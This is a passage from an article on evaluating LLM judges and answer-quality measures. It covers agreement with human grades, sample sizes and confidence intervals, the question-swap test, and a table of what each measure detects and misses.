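It should also consist of answers written by models. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports that a judge's scores for reaching the correct result correlated with human scores at 0.76 when people had written the answers and 0.62 when models had. Using several judges does not replace human grades. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that, on Thai bar exam essays, the model judges readily agreed on the clear-cut parts of the rubric but disagreed on the parts that needed interpretation,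 as deciding whether an answer settles a question often does.

Checking a measure on a single system can also mislead. A measure that estimated only how easy each question was would correlate with human grades, because easy questions get better answers, but it would give every system the same score. Brabant suspects that something like this happened in a test on 96 business questions, where a metric meant to score the retrieved pages correlated at nearly 0.7 with people's ratings of the answers. The remedy is to collect answers from at least two systems for each question and check whether the measure gives a higher score to the answer people prefer.

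### How many answers to grade

An approximate 95% confidence interval for a share p of n answers is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

In the worked example, 34 of the 90 good-looking answers missed the question, a rate of 38% with an interval from 28% to 48%. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 360 good-looking answers, or 400 answers in all. With only 90, an evaluator can say that the gap is large but usually can't tell whether one system's gap is 5 points smaller than another's.

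In the question swap, the judge grades each answer twice, so the interval depends on how many verdicts change. Suppose 23 of the 100 answers pass only under the right question and one passes only under the neighbouring question. D is (23 − 1)/100 = 22 points, with an interval from about 13 to 31. This is enough to show that the judge uses the question, but does so poorly.

These formulas assume that the answers are independent, but several answers to the same question aren't, since a confusing question may produce misses from every system. Evaluators can instead draw random sets of questions from the test, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the result for each set. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of these results. Xie and colleagues used 10,000 such resamples to check their ranking of research agents, and the intervals for the top two did not overlap. No interval accounts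 for mistakes in the criteria, so a larger sample can't help if the evaluator has misunderstood what the askers wanted.

### What each measure detects and misses

| Measure | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' ratings | Whether an answer looks good | Polished answers to a neighbouring question |
| Citation check | Sentences that the linked page does not support | Well-supported answers to another question |
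| Criteria written in advance | Whether the answer settles the question as recorded | False answers of the right form, and any mistake in recording what the asker wanted |
| Nugget recall | Missing facts that a good answer needs | A missing central fact when the others are present, and answers that leave every possibility open |
| Coverage of the request's parts | A whole part of the request left out | Thin treatment of a part |
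| Question reconstruction | Some answers on a different subject | Restated questions, neighbouring questions and false answers; it may also reject very short answers that are right |
| Question swap | Judges that ignore the question or give it too little weight | Judges that only match words, unless the test includes a restated question |
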